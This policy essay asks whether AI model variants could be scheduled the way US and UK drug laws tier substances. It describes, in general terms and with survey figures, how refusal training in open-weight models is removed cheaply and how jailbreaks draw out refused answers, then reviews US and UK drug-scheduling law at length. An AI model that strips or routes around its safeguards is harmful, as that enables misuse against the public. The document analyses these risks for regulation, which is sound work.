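# Restricting AI model variants by legitimate use and misuse potential: what drug scheduling teaches

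## Background: model variants, removed refusals and drug schedules

Drug scheduling sorts substances into legal tiers, called schedules, with stricter duties at the higher tiers. Most countries use some form of it. The main US statute, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, has five schedules. It controls heroin far more tightly than codeine, a painkiller and cough suppressant, although the two are close chemical relatives. Each is a slightly altered form of morphine, and the body turns much of the heroin and some of the codeine back into morphine. Heroin is in Schedule I, the strictest, and doctors may not prescribe it. Codeine is in Schedule II when pure and in less strict schedules in some tablets and syrups, and pharmacies dispense it routinely.

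Could the law restrict one version of an AI model and leave the original unrestricted? Open-weight models make this a practical question. Anyone can download such a model, run it and change it, and some people remove the training that makes it decline harmful requests. They then share a new version with most of the original's abilities and few of its refusals. A ban on the original would affect the researchers and companies that use it for ordinary work. Without any rule, the altered version circulates on much the same terms as the original. Drug scheduling is an obvious place to look for something in between, because regulators have spent half a century distinguishing between nearly identical substances, though not always well.

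### Weights and refusal training

Current AI models consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone who has the file containing the finished weights can run the model and adjust the weights further.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue text plausibly and holds most of the knowledge the finished model will have, but it has had no training in when to refuse. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds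 of millions of dollars, and pre-training takes most of the computing power.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests during post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they rated well. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to working bomb instructions, the model learns to refuse. In adversarial training, developers write requests designed to draw out harmful answers and then train the model to refuse those requests. Some companies also use ratings by AI systems. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, with both human and AI feedback.

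A trained refusal is therefore a pattern in the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned. It has no separate protection, and training the model to comply can gradually remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and further training, so a defence can at most make this onerous. Developers often place filters around a model to catch harmful requests and answers, but a person who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off. Even well-meant further training, such as adapting a model to a new task, can weaken refusals. A legal definition would cover such accidents only if it were based on what the model does rather than on its maker's purpose.

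Removing a model's refusals costs far less than building the original model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University survey of altered models, cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Drugs are easier to control in this respect, because each batch of heroin requires more morphine and chemicals, and police can seize it. An altered model has to be made only once and can then be copied for almost nothing.

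A company that keeps its model's weights private can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

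### Kinds of variant

A model variant is a particular version of a model, and a legal rule would have to distinguish several kinds. The developer produces two of them before any outsider modifies the weights. The base model is the result of pre-training, and some developers publish it. The safety-trained release has also gone through refusal training and is the version the developer intends the public to use. A rule against "models that do not refuse" would cover base models even though nobody had removed refusals from them, because they were never trained to refuse.

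A refusal-removed variant is usually a safety-trained release whose weights someone has altered so that it no longer declines harmful requests. Its other abilities stay largely intact. The press also calls such models "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models with unsafe requests about topics such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulators. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as others five times larger. These figures measure only willingness. A model may comply but give a useless answer, and removing refusals does not add knowledge the model never had.

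Variants can also be made by merging or copying existing models. In a merge, someone blends the weights of two or more models into one, often to give a refusal-removed variant better reasoning. The merged model has more than one parent, so it is not obvious which original it is a version of. A repackaged copy is an existing variant compressed or reformatted to run on ordinary computers. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which reduces accuracy somewhat but usually leaves the model good enough for practical work. The person who makes the copy does not need to remove any refusals, because someone else has already done so. Most of the variants on offer are repackaged copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security research company 10a Labs, found more than two such copies for every original refusal-removed variant.

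Developers also make "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without refusing and normally stay inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September 2026 models mentions such a version, which the company used to test whether AI agents could carry out an online influence campaign. Testing this version makes sense because refusals would hide what the model can do. A helpful-only model behaves much like a refusal-removed variant, but the two differ in who holds them, what they are used for, and whether anyone else can get a copy.

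The same document describes an arrangement that resembles small-scale drug scheduling. Anthropic released one set of weights in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general users, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Because they share the same weights, the two are strictly levels of access to one model rather than separate variants. The arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private, since any user could run published weights without the safeguards outside the model.

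In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that a model gives a harmful answer it would normally refuse. The weights don't change, so the next user has to repeat the trick, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can often block the trick after learning of it. Altering the weights, by contrast, produces a file that behaves the same way for everyone who receives it. This difference matters for a scheduling law because a regulator can list a file but not a jailbreak. Jailbreaks also affect how much danger a refusal-removed variant adds, since it adds less when the unaltered model is easy to jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers using jailbreaks succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries.

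Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required an understanding of its internals. New software then automated the work. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original refusal-removed models a month in the 22 months before the change and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Huo Jingnan's May 2026 National Public Radio story, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), reported over 6,000 such models listed on the largest public host, compared with about 600 in 2024. That count covers only variants made by one removal method and probably includes many repackaged copies, so it is better evidence of how easy these models have become to find than of how many distinct ones exist.

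### What a drug schedule does

Drug schedules sort substances into tiers. A substance's tier determines who may make, sell, prescribe or hold it, what records they must keep, how securely they must store it, and how severe the penalties are for breaking the rules. Officials choose the tier mainly by whether the substance has an accepted use (in US law, a "currently accepted medical use") and by its abuse potential, meaning how likely people are to take it harmfully or without a medical reason. Under the US statute, officials must also consider the risk of dependence, make specific findings and follow a set procedure before placing a substance in a tier.

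The two answers can favour different levels of control. Heroin has high abuse potential and, in US law, no accepted medical use, so it is in Schedule I. Fentanyl is many times more potent than heroin, but as a medicine it is in Schedule II because hospitals rely on it for anaesthesia and severe pain. A drug's schedule can also depend on the preparation, including how much of the drug it contains and what else is in it. Codeine is in Schedule II when pure, in Schedule III in certain tablets that combine it with another painkiller, and in Schedule V in some weak cough syrups. Scheduling by preparation is an attractive pattern for models, since a refusal-removed variant and its original are, in a sense, two preparations of the same thing.

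For models, accepted use would mean a purpose the regulator recognises as legitimate. Misuse potential would mean how much more harm people could do with a variant than without it. A highly capable helpful-only model might then resemble fentanyl, because it is dangerous but has a recognised use, in this case safety testing. A refusal-removed variant of a small, old model might score low on misuse potential even if it complies with every request. The hard cases are capable refusal-removed variants that anyone can download, because some of their users have good reasons. The security executive and the terrorism researcher quoted by WYSU give cybersecurity research, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks as examples.

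*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes replacing the choice between "open" and "closed" AI models with tiered release, in which the degree of openness depends on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. These tiers cover the developer's decision before publishing. A schedule for variants would also have to cover what other people do to the weights afterwards, when the developer can no longer control their use.

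A scheduling regime involves more than its two central questions. First, someone must have the power to assign an item to a tier and a procedure for doing it. Judging accepted use then requires deciding whose purposes count and what evidence establishes them, and there must be some way to measure abuse potential, or misuse potential for a model. Chemists can change a listed molecule slightly and sell the result, so drug laws also try to cover near-copies. This problem is worse with models because altering one can take minutes.

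A regime must also let some people handle what it restricts. Scientists who study a Schedule I drug need official permission, called registration, and AI safety researchers would need an equivalent for restricted variants. Supply controls put duties on drug manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. The nearest counterpart for models is the host, a platform that stores models and offers them for download. All of this requires a statute that empowers a regulator to act. That power has constitutional limits, which may be stricter when the restricted item is a file that people publish.

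## How the law assigns a drug to a schedule

A drug can enter a US schedule in two main ways. Congress can pass a law that puts it there, or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, can issue a regulation after the health department has reviewed the science. The Controlled Substances Act gives the second power to the Attorney General, who usually delegates it to DEA but can still use it directly, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*. Congress wrote the first lists into the Act in 1970. *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, another Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that DEA has made most of the placements since then.

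### Three findings for each schedule

To place a drug by the ordinary regulatory route, DEA must make three findings about it. The required findings differ by schedule.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision |
| II | High | Yes, possibly with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence |
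| III | Lower than in I and II | Yes | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV |

Schedules I and II both require a high potential for abuse, so the choice between them depends on whether the drug has an accepted medical use. If DEA had to schedule heroin and the more potent fentanyl from scratch, it would find that both have a high potential for abuse. It would then find that fentanyl has an accepted medical use, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as a medicine. Fentanyl would also meet the third condition for Schedule II, since abusing it can cause severe dependence, and would go into that schedule. Heroin would go into Schedule I because the FDA has approved no heroin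 product, which leaves it with no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

Heroin's place in Schedule I therefore depends partly on whether American doctors use it as a medicine. If the FDA approved a heroin painkiller, that medicine would qualify for Schedule II, even though the drug would be just as dangerous as before. British hospitals already use heroin for severe pain under its medical name, diamorphine.

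The same logic could put a very capable helpful-only model, which has a recognised use, in a lower tier than a weaker refusal-removed variant that has none. That is defensible if the top tier is for models that nobody outside approved research has a reason to hold. But it would mislead anyone who read the tiers as a ranking of danger.

The criteria for the five schedules also do not cover a drug with no accepted medical use and only a modest potential for abuse. Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse, and the other four schedules require an accepted medical use. DEA has long taken the position that such a drug belongs in Schedule I if the law controls it at all, because no other schedule admits drugs without a medical use. A regulator that copied these criteria for AI would soon meet the same problem with refusal-removed variants of small, old models. Few of them would have a use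 that the regulator recognised, and many would add little to what people can already do. The regulator would have to leave them uncontrolled or put them in the top tier with the most dangerous variants. A tier for variants with low misuse potential and no established use would avoid that choice.

Another weakness of Schedules III to V is that the Act defines them only by comparison. A drug belongs in Schedule IV if its potential for abuse is low relative to the drugs in Schedule III. This works reasonably well when a new drug resembles one already on the list, but it gives officials little help when the drug resembles none of them. It also means that an early misplacement can distort later ones. The people drawing up the first schedule of AI models would have no earlier placements to compare with, so they would need to pick a few well-studied reference models for each tier.

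### The eight factors

The three findings are conclusions. To reach them, officials must first consider eight factors, which DEA's *The Controlled Substances Act* sets out. In plain terms they are:

1. how likely people are to abuse the drug, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. what scientists know about its effects on the body
3. the general state of scientific knowledge about it
4. its past and present pattern of abuse
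5. how widespread, lasting and serious that abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how far it causes psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an "immediate precursor", a chemical that manufacturers turn directly into a drug already under control

The Act has no formula for combining the eight factors, and officials don't score them or give any of them a fixed weight. Accepted medical use is not one of the eight, even though it distinguishes Schedule I from Schedule II, so the agencies had to develop separate tests for it.

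Congress divided the work between two departments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, assesses the drug's effects, the state of knowledge about it, the public health risk, dependence and precursor status. HHS also assesses the scientific and medical side of the three factors about abuse. DEA assesses the law enforcement side of those three, using evidence such as police seizures, trafficking and theft from pharmacies. Marks (2025) describes these powers as exclusive in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, and writes that Congress split them to draw on each department's expertise.

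Responsibility for models could be split in a similar way, with a technical body testing what a variant can do and an enforcement body tracking who uses it and for what. The two factors about existing abuse would be hard to apply to a new variant, because it has no record of misuse. Drug regulators have the same problem with new substances, and they use laboratory results and comparisons to known drugs instead.

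### Evaluation, proposal and hearing

DEA or HHS can start a scheduling proceeding, and so can outsiders by petition, which DEA says include state and local agencies and individual citizens. When a company applies to sell a new drug that has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect on the central nervous system, HHS must notify the Justice Department. Specialists in the FDA's Controlled Substance Staff then assess how likely people are to abuse the drug or become dependent on it. Because the company must apply before it can market the drug, the government learns of it before it goes on sale. There is no equivalent step for a modified open-weight model, which its maker can upload without applying.

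For other drugs, DEA gathers the available data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Controlled Substance Staff does most of this work, assessing all eight factors and recommending a schedule. DEA must accept HHS's scientific and medical conclusions, and it may not control a drug that HHS recommends leaving uncontrolled. A 2024 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel limited how long HHS's view is binding. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), it binds DEA until DEA opens formal rulemaking, after which DEA owes it "significant deference".

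DEA opens rulemaking by publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. Anyone the rule would affect can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a DEA official who takes evidence much as a court would and recommends a decision. The head of DEA makes the final decision, which must rest on substantial evidence in the hearing record. Opponents can then challenge it in a federal appeals court.

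The dispute over two psychedelics, DOI and DOC, shows how such a hearing works when evidence is scarce. Neuroscientists use DOI to study serotonin receptors, and several of them joined a student campaign group in opposing DEA's plan to put both drugs in Schedule I. According to the judge's recommended decision, *Scheduling of DOI and DOC* (2025), the two sides agreed that the medical literature documents no human use of DOI and no deaths from it. They also agreed that buyers of street drugs sold as DOI or DOC cannot know what they bought without chemical analysis, which weakens anecdotes about the drugs' effects. HHS knew of no published reports of physical dependence. DEA relied heavily on animal experiments in which the two drugs acted like hallucinogens already in Schedule I. The judge recommended Schedule I in June 2025, nearly seven years after DEA asked HHS for its evaluation.

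Other cases have moved faster. HHS sent DEA its recommendation on five sedatives, including etizolam, in June 2025, and DEA published a rule on them the following March (Federal Register, 2026). Even at that speed, a regulator reviewing refusal-removed variants one by one could not keep up. At the rate 10a Labs found, thousands of new ones would appear before it finished the first five. A formal hearing might still suit a few decisions with wide effects, such as where to set the line between tiers or whether a whole class of variant has a legitimate use, but individual files would need a quicker technical test.

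### What the auditors found in 2026

On 23 September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of drug scheduling from 2020 through 2025. A DEA judge paused the proceeding on marijuana's schedule while deciding whether to admit the study as evidence, but Hasse (2026) points out in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* that GAO made no finding about cannabis.

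FDA officials told the auditors that the agency had never defined "potential for abuse" and that staff rely on "professional judgment" instead, according to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026). The Act doesn't define the phrase either. Officials do have some guidance from a House committee's 1970 report on the bill, which listed signs of abuse potential, such as people taking the drug on their own initiative instead of on medical advice, or significant amounts leaking out of legal supply. Those signs help establish that a drug has a potential for abuse, but they don't show when that potential becomes "high", the threshold that separates Schedules I and II from the rest.

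The missing definition matters most for unfamiliar drugs. FDA officials gave the auditors the example of xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers now mix into street drugs and that does not closely match anything on the schedules. Bureaucracy Times reports that HHS took three years to answer DEA's request for an evaluation of xylazine, and that DEA had not finished its own review by the spring of 2026. The vague standard probably does not explain the whole delay, but it meant that staff had to work out what they were measuring during the evaluation.

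GAO also found that DEA has no written policies or procedures for evaluating or scheduling substances. DEA replied that the statute is clear and that its staff are qualified scientists who do not need a manual. The FDA had no written policy for its evaluations either, and argued that each one is too individual for a general policy. Its staff learn the eight-factor analysis from one another. The FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which it consults on the science, is more than forty years old and refers to offices that no longer exist. GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions less consistent, and all the agencies involved accepted its recommendations.

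The audit was less critical of cooperation between the agencies. DEA had to ask HHS to evaluate 95 substances during the period and did so every time. It had reached a final decision on 84, and all 84 matched HHS's recommendations. The Drug Report, which opposes easier rules for marijuana, and Hasse, writing in the cannabis magazine High Times, give the same figure.

Perfect agreement between HHS and DEA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the law produces much of it. HHS's scientific conclusions bind DEA at the start and carry heavy weight afterwards. Agreement also doesn't show that both agencies were right. According to Bureaucracy Times, the 95 substances were fewer than half of the 208 on which DEA acted in those years. The law did not require DEA to request an evaluation for the other 113.

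That last figure bears on the argument in Marks's essay that the separation between the two departments has collapsed, though the audit does not settle the matter. DEA followed HHS in every case that went through the full process, which is hard to reconcile with an enforcement agency overriding the scientists. But Congress's division of labour protects scientific judgment only in cases that go through that process, and more than half did not. DEA also has its own interests in the result. It investigates traffickers and licenses the legal drug trade, which the R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 6* describes as wearing two hats, and each new entry on the schedules gives its agents more to enforce.

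A law on model variants could keep the split and fix these faults without losing much. It could define misuse potential by a test and a threshold, require the evaluators to publish their methods, and apply the technical body's findings to urgent cases as well as ordinary ones. The law would be somewhat less flexible, since a fixed test can miss a new kind of danger. But the xylazine case suggests that leaving the term undefined doesn't make officials quick to deal with new dangers.

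### Routes around the full process

The government can sometimes schedule a drug without the full evaluation. DEA can schedule a drug temporarily when it sees an imminent hazard. In July 2026 it announced that it would do this with 7-OH, a chemical in the kratom plant, but not with plant products that contain less than set concentrations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). The Attorney General can also schedule a drug without making the usual findings when an international treaty requires it.

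The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can schedule a drug by statute without considering the eight factors, consulting HHS or making any findings. It put marijuana in Schedule I this way in 1970. The original statute also scheduled heroin and fentanyl, so the reasoning above explains their placement, but no agency had to carry it out at the time. Congress also excluded alcohol and tobacco from the Act, so DEA cannot schedule either of them, however much harm they cause.

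Direct placement by Congress is quick, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. But the placement tends to last, because an agency that wants to move the drug must go through the findings and evaluation that Congress skipped. This would be a bigger problem for AI models, since a statute that named particular variants would quickly go out of date. Legislators could more sensibly set the tiers, tests and exclusions, and leave the lists to an agency.

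### What each schedule triggers

Anyone who handles a drug on any of the five schedules, including manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and researchers, must register with DEA unless the law exempts them. Registrants must keep records of every transaction, maintain inventories and store the drugs securely, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act* describes. These duties affect ordinary medicine, since about a tenth of US prescriptions are for controlled substances. Other duties depend on the schedule.

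| Schedule | Prescriptions | Storage by manufacturers and wholesalers | Production quotas | Usual maximum prison term, first trafficking offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not allowed | Safe or vault | Yes | 20 years |
| II | Allowed, no refills | Safe or vault | Yes | 20 years |
| III | Up to five refills in six months | Locked cage or similar | No | 10 years |
| IV | Up to five refills in six months | Locked cage or similar | No | 5 years |
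| V | Refills as the doctor authorises; pharmacists can sell some products without a prescription | Locked cage or similar | No | 1 year |

DEA's quotas limit how much manufacturers may make of a drug each year. They have no obvious counterpart for models, because a host can copy a file at almost no cost. Registration, records and secure storage carry over better, at least for organisations that lawfully hold a restricted variant and want to continue doing so.

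The largest practical difference in the table is between Schedules I and II. Most of the other entries are the same for both, but a doctor can prescribe a Schedule II drug and not a Schedule I drug. Storage and quota rules change between Schedules II and III. Because the restrictions don't tighten evenly from one schedule to the next, a dispute over a single step can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the step.

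Prison terms follow the schedules only loosely. Bureaucracy Times overstates the schedule's role when it writes as if the schedule decided whether a defendant faces a misdemeanour or a mandatory minimum sentence. Possessing a controlled substance for recreational use is illegal whatever its schedule, as *Controlled Substances, Uncontrolled Law* (2013) points out, and a first offence usually carries at most a year in prison. For large-scale trafficking, Congress wrote a separate list of weights for particular drugs. The ten-year minimum applies to a kilogram of heroin but to only 400 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl. Fentanyl thus attracts the harsher sentence by weight even though it is in a less strict schedule than heroin, which makes sense given its potency.

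Congress has occasionally chosen to separate the rules on access to a drug from the criminal penalties for it. In 2000 it passed a law on GHB, a sedative that criminals had used to drug victims and that a company was developing as a medicine for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. Ordinary GHB went into Schedule I and the approved medicine into Schedule III, so that patients could get it on prescription. A special provision applies Schedule I penalties to anyone who traffics in the medicine.

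### The UK's two lists

British law classifies every drug once for penalties and again for access, and neither classification determines the other. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into Classes A, B and C, which set the maximum penalties. The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 sort the same drugs into five schedules, which determine who may lawfully prescribe, supply and hold them.

| Drug | US schedule | UK class (penalties) | UK schedule (access) |
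|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | I | A | 2 |
| Fentanyl | II | A | 2 |
| LSD | I | A | 1 |
| Diazepam (Valium) | IV | C | 4 |

Heroin shows the difference most clearly. In Britain, the maximum sentence for supplying it is life, the same as for LSD. But doctors can prescribe heroin for pain, while LSD cannot be prescribed this way and researchers need a government licence to hold it. British law can therefore let hospitals use heroin while still treating it as very dangerous and keeping the penalties for dealing it.

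The separation also lets ministers change penalties and medical access independently. The government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004 and back to Class B in 2009, which changed the maximum penalties but not medical access. In November 2018 it moved some cannabis-based medicines from Schedule 1 to Schedule 2, so that specialist doctors could prescribe them, but kept them in Class B. If a single ranking had set both penalties and medical access, each of these decisions would have changed both, and opponents of one change would have had reason to block both.

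Having two lists does not improve the judgments behind them. Ministers must consult an expert body, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, before changing either list, but they don't have to follow its advice. For example, they returned cannabis to Class B after the council had recommended leaving it in Class C. The American system protects expert judgment better in this respect, because the health department's scientific findings are binding.

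For model variants, the British structure, with separate lists for access and penalties, looks like the better starting point. A developer's helpful-only model might need strict security and heavy penalties for leaking it, but still be lawful for registered safety teams to hold. A refusal-removed variant of an obsolete model might have no use that justifies a licence, yet do so little damage that prison for sharing it would be absurd. A single list would force a regulator to decide access and penalties together. With two lists, the regulator could restrict who holds a file without exposing everyone who has already downloaded it to severe penalties.

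## Accepted use: deciding whether a legitimate purpose exists

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. It is still there outside licensed medical programmes, although 40 states had medical marijuana laws by mid-2025. The main obstacle to moving it has been the phrase "currently accepted medical use". Congress never defined the phrase, so the agencies wrote their own tests. Since 2023 the federal government has had two tests, one that marijuana passes and one that it fails. A regulator that restricted AI model variants with refusals removed according to their accepted uses would also have to write its own test.

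### DEA's five-part test

The DEA at first treated accepted medical use as equivalent to FDA approval, and in the 1980s it relied on that definition to put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I. *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) explains that a federal appeals court rejected the definition in 1987 because a drug can lack approval for reasons unrelated to its medical value. For example, the maker may have left patent information out of the application, or no company may have applied because none could patent the drug and profit from it.

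DEA then drew up eight requirements. In 1991, another appeals court found that three of them seemed impossible for any Schedule I drug to meet, including general availability and use by a substantial share of doctors. DEA settled on five requirements in 1992, and a drug without FDA approval must meet them all. In 2016, DEA refused a petition to reschedule marijuana, finding that it met none of the five.

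| Requirement | What it means | Why marijuana failed |
|---|---|---|
| Known and reproducible chemistry | Makers can produce a standard dose | The plant's composition varies from strain to strain |
| Adequate safety studies | Studies of the kind the FDA expects before approval | Too few studies of that kind |
| Adequate and well-controlled studies proving efficacy | In practice, randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or a comparison treatment | Some favourable studies, but none that met the FDA's standard |
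| Acceptance by qualified experts | A national consensus that the drug is safe and effective for a specific disorder | Experts disagreed |
| Widely available scientific evidence | Enough published detail for experts to judge the drug | Too little detail |

More research could in principle have changed four of these answers, but not the one on chemistry, because DEA was judging the whole plant, whose chemistry varies between strains. A company can standardise an extract and win approval for it, but that approval does not extend to the plant.

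### The health department's two-part test

HHS used DEA's five-part test for accepted medical use until it reviewed marijuana in 2023. It then added a second test, which a drug passes if licensed practitioners use it widely under state-authorised programmes and credible scientific evidence supports at least one of those uses. A drug can now qualify by passing either test.

To decide whether use is widespread, HHS considers how many practitioners have clinical experience with the drug, how many bodies that regulate medicine recognise a use for it, and whether the clinical experience is long and broad enough to help judge the drug's uses and safety. No single factor is decisive. Marijuana met this part easily, as HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend it and more than six million registered patients, in 43 US jurisdictions.

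The FDA handled the scientific part. HHS had found at least 15 conditions for which practitioners recommended marijuana, and the FDA chose the seven it expected to have the best evidence. Favourable peer-reviewed studies could count even if they fell short of the standard for drug approval, and so could the support of a professional medical body. Serious safety risks, unfavourable studies and expert advice against the drug counted against a use. The FDA found credible support for three uses: pain, nausea and vomiting (from chemotherapy, for instance), and loss of appetite caused by illness. It reached no overall finding on anxiety, epilepsy, inflammatory bowel disease or post-traumatic stress disorder.

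Marijuana therefore passed without any new trials or any change in the plant. Medical practice had changed a great deal as states set up their programmes, but that change did not count under the five-part test, so the result depended on which test was used.

Wide use is not enough to pass the newer test. In the 1970s some states allowed laetrile, a compound from apricot kernels that sellers promoted as a cancer cure. With enough state programmes, it might have met the first part of the test, but it would have failed the second because it does not work against cancer.

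### The marijuana case from 2022 to 2026

President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's schedule in October 2022, and HHS recommended Schedule III in August 2023. DEA appears to have objected to HHS's new two-part test. Its main concern was that HHS relied too heavily on the decisions of states, which DEA thought generally follow less rigorous procedures than federal agencies must. In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with HHS. It called DEA's five-part test "impermissibly narrow" because DEA did not consider whether practitioners use a drug or whether their regulators allow it. The office concluded that passing the two-part test is enough to establish an accepted use.

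Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed the move to Schedule III the following month, without DEA's backing. The proposal drew over 42,000 public comments, according to Moritz College of Law's *Federal Marijuana Reform Timeline* (2026). The hearing stalled when supporters of the change accused DEA of bias and improper contact with opponents, and the judge retired with the dispute unresolved. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the process as quickly as the law allowed.

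In April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche immediately moved marijuana in FDA-approved products or under a state medical licence into Schedule III. The rest stayed in Schedule I until a new hearing could consider it. Blanche relied on the power to schedule drugs under international treaties, so nobody had to apply either test of medical use. Kreit points out that this appears to conflict with a 1977 appeals court ruling, which let the Attorney General skip the medical findings only as far as a treaty requires. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) reports that opponents had brought three court petitions against the order by June.

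The new hearing ran from 29 June to 15 July. DEA, which had resisted rescheduling marijuana two years earlier, now supported it. In the *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026), DEA's lawyers defended the two-part test and repeated the criticism of the agency's older test. All the outside participants opposed the change, including three states and the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, so only the government and its witnesses argued for it. NORML, which has campaigned for looser marijuana laws since 1970, asked to take part, but DEA turned it down, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026).

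By DEA's account, the witnesses disagreed less about the studies than about the standard the studies had to meet. Corey Burchman, a pain doctor who testified for the government, described moving several hundred patients from opioids to marijuana. Kenneth Finn, a pain doctor on the opposing side, said he had once recommended marijuana for pain but now worried about dosing and control of the product. Bertha Madras, another opposition witness, accepted that some studies support the three medical uses but thought those studies were too weak for FDA approval. DEA answered that FDA approval is a different standard from accepted use.

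In September, the judge paused proceedings over the audit of drug scheduling after a request from three of the opponents. In October, he refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the audit but allowed more briefs (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that DEA again denied that the audit undermined its proposal, while the opponents called the damage from the procedural failings irreparable. The judge had announced no recommendation by early December 2026.

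### Whether DEA read the statute too strictly

Kreit argues, partly from the statute's wording, that Congress never meant to impose the five-part test's requirements. A medical use can be "accepted" among doctors before any agency has "approved" it, and Congress could easily have written "FDA approval" if it had wanted that.

Kreit also found a discarded draft that earlier writers had missed. The bill the Senate passed in January 1970 required a "well documented and approved medical use" for Schedule III. By May, the House version had "currently accepted medical use" instead. Kreit takes this to show that Congress considered a stricter standard and dropped it.

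The phrase "currently accepted medical use" could hardly have referred to the FDA's regulation requiring rigorous controlled trials, because the phrase was in parts of the drug bill from the beginning, before the regulation existed. The FDA issued the regulation only in May 1970, when the bill was already well on its way through Congress, and companies fought it in court until 1973. This timing also weakens DEA's justification for its test, which was that Congress would have relied on existing drug approval standards.

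Nobody recorded a reason for changing the discarded draft's wording, and the official who proposed the new wording described most of that batch of changes as technical, so the draft is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice of a lower standard than it first appears. The argument from timing is better but also limited. Congress had already required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" for drug approval in 1962, so legislators in 1970 knew the general idea of controlled studies, if not the detailed rules. Kreit's history is therefore a stronger argument against requiring modern randomised trials than against requiring controlled studies at all.

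Opponents of rescheduling say that the five-part test is the right one for marijuana and that use under state programmes cannot establish an accepted medical use. Their best argument is one DEA made in 1992. Federal standards for medicines had developed over 64 years, and it would have been odd for Congress to "create a totally new Federal standard" without saying so. A looser test also lets a state legislature, under pressure from voters or an industry, help decide what counts as medicine. The opponents' other arguments, about drug-impaired driving, policing and workplace testing, concern the consequences of rescheduling and have little to do with whether doctors accept the drug. DEA replied that every drug in Schedules II to V raises the same difficulties.

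A court will probably have to decide what "accepted" means. Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that DEA's lawyer told the judge that opponents could not use the hearing to challenge HHS's new standard. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld the five-part test under *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, so judges will now interpret the statute themselves. Kreit expects them to reject the five-part test, though they need not adopt HHS's standard instead.

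### No use without trials, few trials without a use

Under the five-part test, a drug cannot leave Schedule I without large trials, but being in Schedule I makes those trials harder to run. Researchers need extra approvals and a special registration, which can take a long time. Even one randomised trial usually takes several years. University grants seldom cover the cost, and a company has little reason to pay for trials of a plant that it cannot patent.

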